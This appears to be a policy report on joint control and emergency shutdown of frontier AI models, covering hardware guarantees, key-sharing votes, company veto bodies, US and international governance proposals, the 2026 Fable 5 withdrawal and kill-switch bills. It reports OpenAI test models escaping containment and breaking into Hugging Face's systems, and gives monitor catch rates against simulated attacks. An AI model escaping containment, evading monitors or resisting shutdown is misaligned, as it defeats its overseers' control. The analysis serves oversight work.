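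Keyholders could also build their agreement into the chips. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposed adding two components to AI chips. A guarantee processor, a small separate computer, would monitor the data entering and leaving the main chip and could block work that breaks its rules. A tamper-proof enclosure would surround both the chip and the processor. If someone tried to open the enclosure, it would erase the secret keys inside and could permanently disable the chip.

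Such chips could encrypt a model's weights so that only certain other chips could decrypt them, and only with particular safeguards running. They could also require several governments to approve a large training run before it starts. The parties would mostly agree on rules in advance, and the guarantee processor would apply them to each run without contacting anyone.

Control then depends on who can change the rules. Petrie and Aarne set out a procedure in which any k of n approvers can authorise an update:

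1. Someone writes new software for the guarantee processor and sends it to the approvers.
2. Each approver who agrees signs the software's fingerprint with a private key.
3. The chip's owner loads the software and the signatures.
4. The guarantee processor calculates the fingerprint for itself.
5. It ignores signatures from anyone who isn't on its list, and counts each approver only once.
6. It checks every remaining signature against the fingerprint and the approver's public key.
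7. It accepts the update if at least k signatures are valid. Otherwise, the old rules stay in force.

Suppose a chip accepts an update only if at least three of five approvers sign it. It receives five signatures: two from France, one from Japan, one from a company that is not an approver, and one that Brazil gave to an earlier draft of the update. France's two signatures count as one, and the company's doesn't count. Brazil's is invalid because the earlier draft had a different fingerprint. That leaves valid signatures from only two approvers, France and Japan, so the chip rejects the update.

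The approvers can set different thresholds for different changes. For example, a supermajority might have to approve new software, while a smaller majority could adjust a number within a fixed range. Because an update can also change the list of approvers, three approvers could remove the other two under a plain 3-of-5 rule. Changes to the list therefore need a higher threshold than ordinary updates.

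The procedure stops unauthorised changes, but an owner could refuse to install an authorised one. Petrie and Aarne therefore propose that chips stop working unless they regularly receive a new licence, which can require the chip to have a recent version of the rules. To protect owners from excessive restrictions, the designers could guarantee a minimum level of use that no update can remove. But if the software that guarantees this minimum had a security flaw, the approvers couldn't fix it without the owners' cooperation.

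Petrie and Aarne estimated that encrypting the fast links between H100 chips would take about 3% of a chip's computing power, and that encrypting everything that passes between the chip and its memory would take about 11%. They thought that even a 1–2% increase in total cost would, in typical circumstances, be a significant burden on developers. They estimated that an outside research effort would need $10–100 million to develop a working version, which could be in use within two to four years if it proved easy to add to existing chips. Building the components into new chips would take longer. They expected the new chips to replace the old ones in frontier development 3.7 to 7.9 years after a manufacturer started work.

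These chips would need better physical protection than current enclaves have. Petrie and Aarne thought national governments could probably break into even the best existing tamper-resistant enclosures, though they could not estimate the cost per device. The parties would also have to trust the design and the factory, so the proposal calls for open-source designs, inspections of randomly chosen chips, and a supply chain that all parties can monitor.

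A cheaper technique, model locking, ties a model to particular hardware without requiring new chips. *Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware* (Clifford, Saravanan and colleagues, 2024) tests two kinds. A soft lock makes the model slow or inaccurate on the wrong hardware. For example, a developer can train the model to work well only in a number format that few chips support. A hard lock scrambles the weights using a physical characteristic of the right hardware, such as how many clock cycles a chip takes to add numbers repeatedly.

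The clock measurement has at most about a million possible values, far fewer than an ordinary encryption key, and some different products gave the same value. Another hard lock uses tiny manufacturing differences in a chip's memory, which vary from device to device and are much harder to guess. But Clifford and colleagues say none of their locks provides security on its own. A more basic problem for joint control is that whoever owns the right chip can run the model without asking anyone. Locks could still make a stolen copy less useful.

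### How the methods compare

Enclaves are the most practical choice for a large model today. They are already on sale and slow the model only slightly when well configured, but their security against a determined operator is doubtful. The parties could reduce that risk by combining methods, for example by splitting the model and keeping each piece in an enclave on a different party's premises. An attacker would then have to break into all the enclaves, or break into some and pay to retrain the missing pieces.

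| Method | Whose consent a run needs | Cost | What the parties must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave | Any k of n keyholders, if the approved software asks them | 1–3% of throughput when well configured, 30–40% on some standard set-ups | Chip manufacturers, the software inside, and physical security |
| Model splitting | Everyone whose piece is needed | Little extra computation, but constant communication | That retraining a missing piece is too expensive |
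| Secure multi-party computation | Both servers, in the two-server version | 1–5 seconds per pass for small models, far more for large ones | That the servers don't collude |
| Homomorphic encryption | Enough keyholders to decrypt the answer | Up to 10,000 times ordinary computation | That the keyholders decrypt only answers, and that the computer did the right calculation |
| Guarantee processors | Any k of n approvers, who agree on rules in advance | New hardware, and an estimated 3–11% of computing power for encryption | The enclosure, the chip design and the supply chain |
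| Model locking | Only the owner of the right chip | Small to moderate | That an attacker lacks the right chip and won't put in the effort to break the lock |

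## Who has a veto, and how votes decide

Enclaves and divided keys can enforce a group's decision about a model, but someone still has to choose the group and its voting rule. A veto can also work without cryptography, through a company's charter or the law.

Suppose a company's safety committee votes against releasing a model, but the chief executive wants to release it anyway. If the committee's veto exists only in a charter or contract, the engineers can still publish the model, and the committee has to complain to the board or a court afterwards. If a law backs the veto, the company also risks penalties, but the model still works. If the committee holds enough shares of the decryption key to block decryption, the model can't start without its consent. This makes a cryptographic veto the hardest to ignore. But decryption depends only on the number of shares, so keyholders with enough of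 them can unlock a model even when the charter forbids it.

### What company bodies can block

Since 2024, OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has had the power to delay a release until the company has dealt with safety concerns, according to OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices*.

In October 2025, OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company that must pursue a stated public purpose as well as profit. California agreed not to object, on conditions set out in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). The nonprofit that controls the company has a safety and security committee, and a contract gives this committee the right to approve the company's actions on safety and security. The committee can halt a release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. On safety and security matters, the company's directors must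 consider only OpenAI's mission, not investors' profits. Neither side can end the memorandum alone, and a San Francisco court would hear any dispute over it. This gives the committee's veto some legal backing, though the public is not a party to the agreement.

Fortune (2025) reported that Zico Kolter, the computer scientist who chairs the committee, declined to say whether it had ever halted a release. In May 2026 he testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. According to Not For Private Gain's *Sept. 2026 Update* (2026), a report by advocacy groups, Kolter said the committee had formally requested two delays and had caused others by asking for more data before its final review. He said nobody had pushed back. So the committee does use its power, but his account doesn't show what would happen if OpenAI's managers refused to comply.

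OpenAI has not published the contract, so outsiders don't know which decisions count as safety and security. When Not For Private Gain wrote its report, every director of the nonprofit except Kolter also sat on the company's board, and the groups found no public evidence that the committee had its own staff. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, has since added the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano to the committee. He will be a non-voting observer on the company's board, so the committee now has two members who are not directors of the company.

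A veto over releases also comes too late to prevent harm that a model causes before its release. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing internally had escaped their test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems. The committee oversees development as well as releases, so it may have had the authority to stop the tests. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about earlier containment failures.

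OpenAI and Microsoft also set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review models before launch, but it is unclear whether the board can still block anything. Such a veto works only if someone asks for approval. Rosie Campbell, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, testified in the Musk trial that test versions of ChatGPT launched in India through the Microsoft partnership without initial safety or board approval, according to Courthouse News' *AI safety gets spotlight in Musk-OpenAI feud*. Musk's lawyer also argued that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review, Piedmont Exedra reported.

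The October 2025 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft gives outsiders a narrower power. According to OpenAI, an independent panel of experts must verify any declaration by the company that it has reached AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that can do most human work). Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods last until the panel verifies AGI or until the end of 2030, whichever comes first. The panel can therefore delay the end of these valuable rights, but it can't stop anyone from running the model.

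Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust influences the company mainly by electing and removing directors. Its trustees have no financial interest in the company and hold special shares that give them this power. Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026. According to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, the filing lets the trust choose a majority of the board but not dismiss the chief executive directly. The seven co-founders have 50.1% of the votes on the remaining directors and on general shareholder matters. The trust must also receive notice of certain actions, according to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, but notice does not let it block them. If the trustees objected to a release, they would have to persuade the directors, or replace them and wait for the new board to act.

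The trust has one direct veto, under Anthropic's policy on catastrophic risks. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that both the board and the trust must approve a model's risk report if Anthropic justifies going ahead partly on the grounds that the model adds little to the danger from competitors' models. The trust is not known to have refused such a report. Williams and Freund analysed the February 2026 version of the policy, which dropped language implying that Anthropic would pause if it couldn't keep the risks acceptable. They suggested that Anthropic could also require the board's approval before deploying any model above a certain level of capability.

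These powers can be weakened or removed by changing the documents that establish them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a voluntary framework that has gone through nine versions since September 2023, five of them between February and July 2026. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an essay written before the share filing, pointed out that a supermajority of stockholders could amend the trust's powers.

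### Thirty days for the US government

The order that took Fable 5 offline in June 2026 showed that the US government can use the law to block a model. Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, which relies on cooperation instead. According to the official text, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the government and developers would work together like this:

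1. A developer asks whether its new model is a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency sets the threshold, using classified tests of what models can do in cybersecurity.
2. If the model is covered, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
3. The developer and the government together choose the partners who get early access.

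TechTarget (2026) reported that an earlier draft of the order gave the government 90 days. JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* (2026) described the 30 days as the period before public release, but under the order they come before the release to trusted partners. The order does not limit how long those partners can have the model before the public does. Taking part is voluntary, and under the order's own terms, this part of it cannot be read as authorising a mandatory licence.

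The government justifies early access on defensive grounds. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presents the order as a way to strengthen cybersecurity and protect critical infrastructure. The order also tells agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, including covered models where appropriate, and to coordinate repairs to software flaws. Anthropic gave the same reasoning for Project Glasswing, but under the order the government helps decide who gets access first.

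The next big release, OpenAI's GPT-5.6, came before the framework was ready. OpenAI had planned to open the model to everyone, but on 26 June it launched a limited preview at the government's request. Altman began his public announcement with the words "Bad news". RANE's *U.S. Trump Administration Asks OpenAI to Limit Release of Next Frontier Model* (2026) described the customers as government-approved organisations. OpenAI put it more softly, saying it had shared the partners' participation with the government. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared the model for a broad launch.

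The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August and declined to publish it. It was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders didn't know, among other things, which models it covered.

Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), where he argues that the framework is voluntary in name only. In his view, the administration now decides which standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it, without explicit authority from Congress. OpenAI received its request two weeks after the government had forced Anthropic's models offline, so it had good reason to think that refusing would hurt it. Conner worries about favouritism because nobody outside the government can see how it chooses. For example, it could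 secretly give one political party early access to a model before an election, or hold back one company's model while clearing a competitor's.

The GPT-5.6 episode supports part of this argument. OpenAI wanted an open launch and didn't get one, so the request had an effect. But the episode doesn't show what would have happened if OpenAI had refused. The order contains no penalty, and the government would have needed another power, such as export controls, to force the company to comply.

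Developers also have little protection if a review runs past its deadline. The order creates no rights enforceable against the government in court, so a company whose review lasted 45 days could not sue under the order alone for breach of the 30-day limit. Heath (2026), in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, criticised the order for relying on broad executive discretion and trying to bypass ordinary rulemaking and accountability. Representative Don Beyer, a Democrat who co-chairs Congress's AI caucus, instead complained that it left companies free to release powerful models.

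De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that reviewing such models before release is reasonable in principle, but objects to secret rules. By August, roughly 100 organisations had early access through the process, and the government had published no criteria for choosing them. She wants the government to publish which kinds of ability trigger a review, limit how long a review can take, give written reasons and allow an appeal to another authority. Under her proposal, if the time ran out, the developer could release the model unless the government invoked a specific legal power to stop it.

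Some secrecy would still be possible under De Mooy's scheme. The US government has long published the key lengths at which encryption products need export review, while keeping its methods of assessing them classified. AI models are harder to regulate this way because nobody knows exactly what a model can do until it exists. Developers know in advance how much computing a training run will use, but De Mooy notes that this is a crude guide to danger, since further training can add abilities with little extra computing. With a public threshold, developers could know when to expect a review, and the results of classified tests could determine what happens next.

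Conner also accepts that the government's action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and that presidents may need a temporary power to restrict a model. He wants Congress to grant this power with mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how the government should use a veto, rather than whether it should have one.

### Nine founders and one majority

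Some proposals would give several governments a veto over the same model. One of the most detailed is *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to very advanced AI. The paper proposes an "Intelsat for AGI", named after the international organisation that ran early communications satellites. Forethought says the specifics are almost certainly wrong, but they are precise enough to work out who could block which decisions.

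The project would have nine founding members: the US, the UK, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. It would hire one or more companies to build AGI. Member countries would need the project's approval to train any other model using more than 10^27 arithmetic operations.

Votes would follow ownership. The US would hold 52% of the equity, and the other eight founders would share 15%. Another 10% would go to countries in good standing, those that respected the project's limits on training. Other countries, companies and individuals could buy the remaining 23% in stages, but only countries would vote.

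Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the US, with 52% of the votes, could make them alone. Major decisions, such as deploying a model, releasing its weights or setting limits on how it behaves, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders. The US could block any of these, because the other members' combined votes fall short of two-thirds. Any four founders could also block them, because only five would be left to agree. Four of the smaller founders might together hold just 7.5% of the votes.

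This second veto depends on the requirement for six founders, which Forethought's draft treaty omits. The draft requires only two-thirds of the votes. A major decision could therefore pass even if all eight other founders objected, because the US and everyone else would together have up to 85% of the votes.

The US might not even need the others. If companies bought all of the 23%, only 77% of the equity would carry votes. The US's 52% would then give it 67.5% of those votes (52 ÷ 77), just over two-thirds. The same would be true before the project had sold any of the 23%. Forethought probably doesn't intend this, since it wants the US to be constrained on major decisions. The treaty could prevent it by counting votes as a share of all equity, or by restoring the requirement for six founders.

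The weights would follow a different rule. If technically feasible, the project would encrypt them and give each of the nine founders a part, and six founders would have to agree to decrypt them. Each founder would count equally, so the 52% would give the US no advantage. Blocking decryption would take four founders, so the US could not do it alone.

| Decision | What it takes | The US alone | Any four other founders |
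|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | More than half of the votes | Can pass or block it | Cannot block it |
| Major, in Forethought's summary | Two-thirds of the votes and six founders | Can block it | Can block it |
| Major, in the draft treaty | Two-thirds of the votes | Can block it, and might be able to pass it | Cannot block it without other countries |
| Decrypting the weights | Six founders | Cannot block it | Can block it |

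Six founders could therefore decrypt a model without the US, although deploying it against a US vote would break the charter. Of the 84 possible groups of six founders, 28 don't include the US. Such a group might also be able to run the model, because half of the project's computing power would be outside the US.

Forethought's main worry is that the US might seize the data centres once the project had built AGI. A vote would be little use then, because enforcing the agreement is a major decision, and the US could use its 52% of the vote to block any action against itself. With the key divided, the US would still need five other founders to unlock the weights, but this wouldn't help if a data centre on US territory already held them in readable form. Forethought also proposes kill switches that all the founders' leaders could use.

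The project could bring the key into line with the charter by giving the US extra shares, much as Shamir's company president had three. Suppose the US holds four shares, the other eight founders hold one each, and decryption takes nine of the 12. The US and any five others would have enough shares. The US and four others would have only eight, as would all the other founders without the US. The US still couldn't unlock the weights alone, but the others could no longer unlock them without the US. Countries that worry more about a US veto than about a breach of the charter might prefer the original six-of-nine rule.

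### Deadlock

Requiring wide agreement makes a project harder to misuse but more likely to stall. If each of the nine founders independently supported 80% of proposals, 91% of proposals would get at least six votes. If the US had to be among those in favour, the figure would be 75%, and if all nine had to agree, it would be 13%. The calculation ignores other countries' votes and the influence governments have on one another. Still, a two-thirds rule leaves much more room for disagreement than unanimity does. Forethought prefers a coalition to a UN-led project partly because a coalition would be less vulnerable to stalemate in the Security Council, where each of the five permanent members has a veto. It still counts bureaucracy and the risk of falling behind competitors among the main drawbacks of its own proposal.

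The harm from a deadlock depends on what happens without a decision. If the founders can't agree to deploy a new model, it stays locked and deployment is delayed. But if a model already in use has a dangerous fault, and repairing it means changing the limits on its behaviour, the repair is also a major decision. The US or any four other founders could then keep the faulty model in service by voting against the repair.

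A charter can reduce this risk with separate rules for emergencies. For example, it could let any three founders suspend a model for 72 hours, after which the suspension would end unless six founders confirmed it. The three could misuse this power to cause a delay, but not to give anyone wider access. The charter would also have to prevent them from renewing the suspension by themselves, or three founders could keep a model offline indefinitely.

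Emergency rules for unlocking a model are more dangerous. If three shares are enough to decrypt the weights in an emergency, they are enough at any other time, because a key-sharing scheme can't check whether there is an emergency. A charter could define an emergency and punish false claims of one, but the punishment would come after the keyholders had unlocked the model. Software in an enclave could apply different thresholds to different commands, for example requiring six approvals to start a run and one or two to stop it.

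## Shutting a model down in an emergency

A group that needs only one or two votes to stop a model still has to carry out the decision. Ending every running copy and preventing new ones from starting takes five things, which people have to arrange in advance:

1. Someone with the authority to order it, whom the operators will obey at any hour.
2. A list of every running copy, including those under test inside the company.
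3. A way to reach every cloud host and reseller, and an agreement that they will act at once.
4. A way to end open sessions and agents (programs that use a model to work through a long task on their own).
5. A rule for restarting, which says who decides and what evidence they need.

The list of copies is hard to compile because a model often runs inside other companies' products, sometimes under another name. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's guide for affected businesses, recommends checking model names, aliases, routing rules and fallback settings. It also recommends finding out whether any supplier could keep sending requests to a suspended model.

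Shutting down a model may not stop the agents that use it, because agents act outside the model. An agent may switch to another model, and programs it has already started can keep running. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes Agent Kill Switch, a product that Salesforce's MuleSoft sells. An operator can use it to halt one request, one session, one agent or a company's whole account, and it blocks the credentials the agent needs for its work.

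Someone also has to notice the emergency. After its models broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI overhauled its response system so that an automated monitor now reads the agents' written reasoning and alerts staff, who must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI says this monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in, though it is easier to design a monitor for an attack that has already happened. Anthropic's figures, from a report on Claude Opus 4.6, are less encouraging. Its monitor had ten chances to catch each of 40 simulated attacks. According to Axios, it caught eight of the attacks every time and never caught 20 of them.

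### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5, a model that the public was already using. Anthropic had released it on Tuesday 9 June, after telling the government the date several times and hearing no objection, according to a source close to the company. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) describes what followed. On Thursday evening, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic and one of its cloud hosts, told senior officials that its researchers had found a jailbreak. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning. Officials then spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model.

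At 1 pm on Friday, according to an Anthropic source, the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a national security threat, which it did not describe. Anthropic left them running. The Commerce Department's order arrived at 5:21 pm, and by about 10 pm users had lost access to Fable 5.

The order was an export control. The letter, quoted by News Times (2026), required Anthropic "until further notice" to get a licence before providing either model to a foreign person anywhere. Even inside the United States, the law treats giving controlled technology to a foreign national as an export to that person's home country (a "deemed export"). The department can impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter, without first consulting the public. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told Congress in July that other agencies had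 not reviewed the letter and had not needed to (S&P Global, 2026).

Officials described the order as a last resort. White House adviser David Sacks wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*). Axios' *Scoop* reported that another official wanted the models locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences. Semafor reported that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group of using the jailbreak, but Semafor couldn't establish what evidence the government had. Anthropic said officials had never raised this with the company.

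Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the jailbreak as narrow, essentially asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The company argued that nobody could release a new model if every developer had to meet the same standard. Anthropic later found that every model it tested, including the less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one working exploit in Amazon's report. Katie Moussouris, who runs the company Luta Security and had read the report, told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders normally ask. A group of security leaders also urged the government to lift the controls. But the order had some support outside the administration. Mark Kelly, a Democratic senator, said he agreed with it, according to the law firm Steptoe.

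The public evidence favours Anthropic's view of how dangerous the jailbreak was. Kessler said the government had assessed the risks itself, but officials never publicly described a specific threat. Their request for a fix is easier to defend, because Anthropic trained a filter against the technique within three weeks.

The order covered only foreign nationals, but Americans lost access to the models too, because Anthropic could not verify nationality in real time. An imperfect check would not have been enough. If 100 million foreign nationals used the models and a check caught 99% of them, a million would still get through, and the government could treat each one's access as an unlicensed export. The order also applied to Anthropic's foreign employees. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, pointed out that such a control could lock out some of the researchers needed to fix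 the problem.

The models came back in stages:

| Date in June and July 2026 | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Available to the public | Available to selected defenders |
| 12 June | Off for everyone | Off for everyone |
| 26 June | Still off | Cleared for about 100 approved US organisations |
| 30 June | Controls lifted | Controls lifted |
| 1 July | Available to the public again | Available to approved US organisations |

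The letter of 26 June, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), listed organisations that could use Mythos 5 without a licence. It also cleared their foreign employees and Anthropic's own. Anthropic could follow it precisely because it knows which organisation an account belongs to. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time.

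Officials had given different accounts of what would end the ban. Sacks wanted the jailbreak fixed, while the official quoted in Axios wanted time to harden the government's own defences. Much of the eventual agreement had little to do with the fault that started the dispute. In the letter lifting the controls, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks proactively, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity, according to the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. Anthropic also promised to tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks, let them test its repairs, provide staff and computing power for joint research, and give earlier access to some future models. The letter removed the licence requirement for both models, but Mythos 5 remained limited to approved US organisations.

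The episode shows that a developer can withdraw a hosted model worldwide in less than five hours. The State of AI's *The Amazon phone call that switched off Fable 5 for every enterprise* (2026) reports that other companies' services, including Amazon Bedrock, Microsoft's Azure Foundry and GitHub Copilot, also lost access to it, and that running sessions began to fail. But this was an easy case, because the developer obeyed the order and the model did not resist. It was also not a full shutdown, since the order restricted who could have access and Anthropic's American employees could lawfully have kept running both models internally.

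The order's legality is doubtful. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, Commerce cited a rule on military-intelligence use by parties from certain countries, including China and Russia, but restricted foreign nationals from every country. A deemed export also requires the "release" of a technology. Fable 5's weights are clearly a technology, but its users never receive them. Commerce said in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules. It could reply that access is nearly as good as a copy because foreign laboratories can distill a model from its answers. Rozenshtein notes that the House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought the existing rules didn't cover it. The company Legion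 Legaltech sued the government on 23 June, and Commerce lifted the controls a week later.

### Starting a model and stopping it

In June, one department could order the shutdown and one company could carry it out. If several parties share control of a model, they need a voting rule for stopping it, which can differ from their rule for starting it. If nine parties need six votes to start a model and six to stop it, any four can keep a faulty model running by voting against a shutdown or not answering. If stopping it takes only two votes, any two parties alarmed by a fault can end the run.

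How long the parties' consent lasts also affects how the model can be stopped. If the parties vote only once, to start the model, it runs until somebody stops it. If permission expires every day unless six parties renew it, any four can stop the model by not renewing it.

The table compares four rules for nine parties, using invented figures. It assumes that the parties act independently and that each has a 50% chance of recognising a real emergency and acting in time. Each also has a 2% chance per month of trying to stop the model without good reason, through a false alarm or sabotage.

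| Rule | Chance of stopping in a real emergency | Chance of a needless stop in a month | Parties needed to keep the model running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each party has a kill switch | 99.8% | 17% | 9 |
| Any two can stop it | 98% | 1.3% | 8 |
| Permission lapses unless six renew it | 75% | 0.002%, plus missed renewals | 6 |
| Six must vote to stop it | 25% | Practically zero | 4 |

Giving each party its own kill switch is the quickest and most reliable way to stop a dangerous model, but also the easiest to abuse. A thief needs to steal only one switch, and a government that wants to hurt a rival's economy can use its own. Requiring a second party to agree cuts the chance of a needless stop from 17% to 1.3% a month, and lowers the chance of stopping the model in a real emergency by less than two percentage points. On these figures, requiring a second party is well worth it, but less so if the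 two parties who notice the danger can't reach each other or if one government controls both.

Lapsing permissions work even when nobody notices a problem. *Dead-switches as AI safety tools* compares them to a dead man's switch, which triggers by default when its operator can no longer act. An attack that cuts off the parties therefore stops the model instead of protecting it from shutdown. The 75% in the table doesn't include this advantage because it is based on the assumption that parties who don't recognise the emergency will renew as usual.

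The disadvantage is that accidents can also stop the model. If each party has a 5% chance of missing any given renewal, the chance that at least four miss the same one is 0.06%. The chance of at least one accidental stop in a year is then about 3% with weekly renewals and about 21% with daily renewals. A saboteur can also stop the model by disrupting communications. Longer permissions reduce these risks but delay an emergency stop. If an emergency begins at a random time, the permission takes an average of 12 hours to run out with daily renewals and three and a half days with weekly renewals. OpenAI's 30-minute rule works in a similar way but faster, since the pause happens unless a person clears the alarm.

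Chips could also enforce permissions that expire, as Petrie and Aarne proposed. Axios describes a similar 2024 plan by the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. Under that plan, countries with access to advanced chips would have to coordinate so that all such chips had the mechanism.

Requiring six votes to shut a model down prevents sabotage by a minority, but in the example the shutdown fails three times out of four. Someone who wants to keep a dangerous model running needs to bribe or delay only four parties. The rule works much better for a planned retirement than for an emergency, because a planned retirement leaves weeks to persuade doubters.

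The parties can combine these rules. For example, any two might be able to pause the model, with a lapsing permission as a backup in case nobody can act. They would also need a rule for what happens when the pause ends. Any four parties can force the model back on if it restarts unless six object, but any four can keep it off for good if a restart needs six approvals. Staying off is the safer default for a model that might be dangerous. However, two parties with a false alarm would then need to convince only two more to end a useful service, so the charter should specify what evidence the parties must consider before refusing a restart.

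### What the law requires

In 2024, a California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers of the largest models to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly. This meant stopping a model's training, the model itself and all versions derived from it, as long as the developer controlled them. Operators of large computing clusters would have needed a similar ability to cut off customers' models. Developers would also have had to consider whether a sudden stop could disrupt critical infrastructure. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, arguing that its focus on the largest models could give the public a false sense of security.

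California's later law, SB 53, in force since January 2026, has no shutdown clause. It requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including how they respond to critical safety incidents. They must report such incidents to the state within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires reports within 72 hours. A developer could comply with both laws and still have no tested way to switch its model off.

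The EU's AI Act gives the authorities more power. The European Commission can request that the provider of a general-purpose model restrict, withdraw or recall it, and can fine a provider that doesn't comply. The provider has to work out how to carry out the request. The Act's rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring and running critical infrastructure, also require that a person can interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar, but these rules do not apply yet.

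Congress has passed no general AI law, so the federal government relies on older statutes such as the one behind the June order. The accord that Trump and the heads of the largest AI companies signed in September is voluntary, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the House of Representatives in July. The bill covers systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing to develop, if the company that offers them earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. The company would have to be able to stop inference, cut off users' access, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down. The Department of Homeland Security would also consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing the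 system, disabling one ability, or moving the work that depends on it to a backup or an earlier version. These would help where a sudden stop could itself cause harm, for example in a hospital.

After a serious incident, the department could order any of the four actions. The company would have to preserve the weights and logs, notify users where practicable and confirm that it had obeyed, which the department would then verify. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. If the department did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also go to court. Defying an order could cost it up to $20 million a day.

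Incidents covered by the bill include a model interfering with a shutdown, pursuing goals nobody intended, or behaving in unintended ways that kill at least ten people or do $100 million of damage. Amazon's jailbreak of Fable 5 would probably not have qualified. The bill also excludes anything that happens during structured testing. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face break-in began inside a test with an unreleased model. OpenAI disclosed the break-in two days before Lieu and Moran introduced the bill. In late November the bill was still in committee.

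The FRONTIER Act, another bipartisan bill, would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, meaning at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the Secretary could issue a provisional order for up to 45 days on a preliminary judgement. A final order would need a written finding and last up to 90 days, renewable only with a fresh finding. Every order would have to state the conditions for lifting it, and the Secretary would have to justify it at a hearing if the developer asked for one. Help with building a cyberweapon would count towards the risk only if that help is not otherwise publicly available. Public availability was also Anthropic's main point about the jailbreak in June.

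### Emergency orders that expire

The Atlantic Council published its own proposal after Fable 5 returned. The government would have to produce a written finding of broad, ongoing harm before ordering a company to suspend a model that the public is using. The finding would go to the commerce and intelligence committees of both houses of Congress within 48 hours. The order would expire after 30 days unless the government renewed it with new evidence.

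| | Order of June 2026 | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act | Atlantic Council |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reason for an order | Commerce requires a licence | An incident has occurred | A catastrophe is present or impending | Broad, ongoing harm |
| What Congress gets | No automatic notice | A report, with no deadline | Each order | The finding, within 48 hours |
| When it ends | "Until further notice" | No fixed date | 45 or 90 days, unless renewed | 30 days, unless renewed |

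Under the proposal, Congress would have received a written finding by the evening of Sunday 14 June. The time limit would have made no difference, because Commerce lifted the order on 30 June, before it would have expired on 12 July. The finding would have mattered more, because officials would have had to say what harm the jailbreak was doing. It is hard to see how they could have shown harm that was both broad and ongoing, so the June order would probably have failed this test.

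That is also the main weakness of the test. A government that learns a model gives reliable instructions for making a dangerous virus should not have to wait until someone uses them, when a shutdown would be too late to help. The FRONTIER Act handles this better because it covers an impending catastrophe as well as one already under way. Its provisional orders also let the government act before completing a full finding, which could save hours.

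Requiring new evidence for renewal could also end an order too early. If a developer had not repaired a dangerous fault after 30 days, the risk might be unchanged, with no new evidence to report. Requiring the government to show that the danger still exists would be enough. Notice to Congress is a limited check, since committees can't overturn an order. But it would give the reasons for the order to people with the authority to question them, and a short delay for classified details would do little harm.

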